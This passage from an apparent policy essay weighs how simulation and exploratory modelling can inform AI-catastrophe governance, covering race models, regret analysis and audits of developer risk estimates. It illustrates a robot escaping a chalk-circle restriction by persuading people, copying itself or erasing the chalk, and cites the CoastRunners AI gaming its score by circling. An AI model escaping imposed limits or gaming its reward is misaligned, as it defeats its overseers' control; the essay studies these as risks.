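Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last premise with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or do something its designers never foresaw. To capture at least one of these escapes, a model must include other agents that react flexibly, a way for the AI to copy itself, restrictions that are themselves part of the simulated world, or processes unknown to the AI's designer.

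Any argument from the runs also requires that the people who built or chose the model tried to make it reasonably accurate. The rules of chess, for example, accurately model the board game but not a war between medieval kingdoms.

A rigorous theoretical argument requires a model that experts can solve, meaning that for each goal of interest, an outstanding team could find a strategy and prove that it is nearly optimal. This is possible for simple decision problems and some kinds of poker, but not for the real world.

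The other conditions all seem to make the model harder to solve, and none of the environments that Kovarik and colleagues use to illustrate those conditions is solvable in this sense. Experiments are the alternative to proof, but they may require building ever more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if it is real. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk exists.

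The weakest step in the argument is the inference from complexity to insolubility. It is supported by examples, not a proof, and is presented as a possibility. One proposed solution is to divide the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. For instance, one group could study whether restrictions hold against a strong AI, and another could study how much disruption people could survive. This works only to the extent that the parts are independent.

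The two-laboratory race fails most of these conditions. Catastrophe is a basic event that follows a fast move with probability $d$, and nobody can dismantle anything. The race can still be used to study how laboratories respond to a given danger, but it provides no evidence about whether $d$ is large or zero. Roussel and colleagues likewise assume, rather than derive, a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. Race models of this kind therefore provide no evidence to someone who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous at all.

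Part of the argument does not apply to simulation, because a program can simulate a world that nobody can solve. Kovarik and colleagues accept that an environment that meets every condition except solubility could still be useful for experiments. But the program still needs the right structure, and simulation has its own problems.

The most serious limitation is that the hypothesis concerns an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, while a simulated AI can only search as well as its program allows. If humanity survives a thousand runs with a mediocre AI, we learn little about a much stronger one. A run that ends in extinction is more informative, since it shows that extinction by that path is possible in a world with those rules.

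It is also hard for programmers to include processes that they don't know about. To get around this, one team could build the simulated world and another could design the AI without seeing the world's rules. Programming errors can sometimes introduce unknown processes too. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI exploited the scoring system by going round in circles instead of finishing the race.

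Even if a simulation is faithful, finding out why a run ended in disaster may be nearly as hard as explaining a real disaster, because the simulated world may be nearly as complicated as the real one.

### Exploring instead of predicting

Steven Bankes, an analyst at RAND, had watched military modellers struggle with the same problem. His *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992) tells a fictional story in which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff commission a combat simulation to guide weapons purchases. Experts include every detail that might affect a battle. The program grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. Critics find unrealistic results, and each repair risks new errors. The project eventually collapses, and work on a successor begins immediately.

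In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1993) traces such failures to a confusion between using models to predict and using them to explore. Engineers can test some models against experiments and then use them to predict. This is impossible for most policy questions, so no single model can be shown to be the right one. Computational experiments can still aid reasoning under significant uncertainty, and Bankes calls this use exploratory modelling. A run is then an experiment on the model, and its result gives information about what the assumptions imply.

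Analysts therefore start from a particular question and use several small models instead of one large one. They begin with coarse versions, find out which factors could change the answer, and add detail only to those factors. Bankes also warns that builders of large models tend to describe in detail whatever is easy to model and neglect the rest. In an AI race, for example, spending on computer chips is easier to model than trust between governments.

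Exploratory models can support a decision without predicting anything. As Bankes puts it, "The argument is the central result, not the outputs of any computer program." An analyst might collect the worst cases for a government that wants to avoid them, or look for the conditions under which spending makes a difference. The analyst can also argue *a fortiori* that if a safety rule is worth adopting under assumptions chosen to make it look bad, it is also worth adopting under more favourable ones.

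The approach suits deep uncertainty, in which people can't agree on the right model or the probabilities to put into it. To apply it to AI governance, an analyst lists the measures a government could take, the outcomes that different groups care about, and the things nobody can predict, such as how fast AI improves and how companies respond to danger. The analyst then simulates every measure under hundreds of combinations of assumptions and uses scenario discovery to find the conditions under which each measure fails.

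A government can compare policies without weighting the versions of the model if it looks at each policy's regret, which is how much worse the policy does in a given version than the best policy for that version. Across the five versions in the table, the fine's largest regret is about 4 percentage points, in the version where the laboratories don't expect to pay. The largest regret is 9.1 points for disclosure and 18.5 for doing nothing, both in the version where the laboratories always take the better action. A government that wanted to keep its largest regret as small as possible would choose the fine.

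Critics can reply that the result now depends on the choice of versions instead of on the probabilities. The version in which laboratories never make a mistake fits human behaviour badly, so an analyst who wanted to recommend disclosure could justify leaving it out. Disclosure's largest regret would then fall to 4.2 points, almost level with the other policy's.

This objection is sound, but exploration can also identify the disagreement that matters. Suppose officials accept the original version and doubt only whether the laboratories expect to pay the fine. The fine then gives a lower risk than disclosure if the probability that the laboratories expect to pay is above about 62 percent. Officials may find this probability easier to argue about than the probability of catastrophe, and they can look for evidence in how companies have responded to large fines before.

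Giving up the single probability makes some decisions harder, however. An insurer can't set a premium without one, and a government that has to divide its budget between AI, pandemics and nuclear war needs some way to compare them. Exploratory modelling helps a government choose between policies for AI, but doesn't show how much to spend on them.

### Who models, who audits, and false precision

A government that wants numerical risk estimates has to decide who produces them. Touzet and colleagues describe one possible arrangement, in which regulators require developers to model the risks of their systems, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the limits to democratic debate, since no model can determine how much risk a society should accept.

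Developers know most about their own systems, but they also have the most to gain from a low risk estimate. Suppose a regulator set a limit of 12 percent, which is far too high for real use but fits the two-laboratory example. Without any policy, the original version of the model gives 12.4 percent, above the limit, while the version with weakly responding laboratories gives 10.6 percent, below it. A developer could choose the second version, report every calculation correctly and obtain approval, and an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

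Auditors therefore need to be able to change the model as well as rerun it. They should ask which actors and actions the developer left out, replace the choice rule, and check whether the result stays below the limit. Leveson's advice on safety cases also applies here. According to Touzet and colleagues, Leveson thinks people who try to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't, and should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

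Even an honestly reported figure can mislead readers. Touzet and colleagues warn of quantitative bias, the tendency to give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones, when their accuracy is doubtful. Bankes describes the result as an "illusion of analytic certainty". In the two-laboratory race, the figure of 12.4 percent is calculated correctly to one decimal place, but using another plausible choice rule changes it by up to six percentage points.

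Reporting more of the uncertainty helps. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a six-level scale, numbered 0 to 5, by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. At level 0 an analyst only names the hazard, and at level 3 gives a single best estimate. Level 4 is a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each amount of harm, but it mixes bad luck with lack of knowledge. At level 5 the analyst presents a family of such curves, and the distance between them shows how far the sources disagree. Nested sampling can produce such a family, with one curve for each start. An analyst can add curves for other structures, but not for structures that nobody has thought of.

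Other industries don't rely on probabilities alone. Nuclear regulators require plants to withstand a fixed list of severe accidents, and an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, accepts only evidence that someone can verify. It doesn't use probabilistic risk assessments because nobody can verify their results. Engineers do, however, estimate probabilities for new technologies without a track record, including the probability that a lithium-ion battery will catch fire.

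Regulators of AI could use simulations to find scenarios for tests of this kind. If one run in 10,000 ends with a laboratory hiding a dangerous result while its regulator is understaffed, a government could require laboratories and regulators to show that they would cope with that situation. They would only need to agree that it could happen, not how likely it is. Touzet and colleagues caution that such guarantees are hard to give for an AI system itself, because its developers don't fully understand how it works. They therefore recommend research into AI that engineers can prove is safe. In the meantime, governments could more easily set tests for the parts of the scenario that people control, such as how quickly a regulator receives a warning and whether it has the authority to stop a training run.
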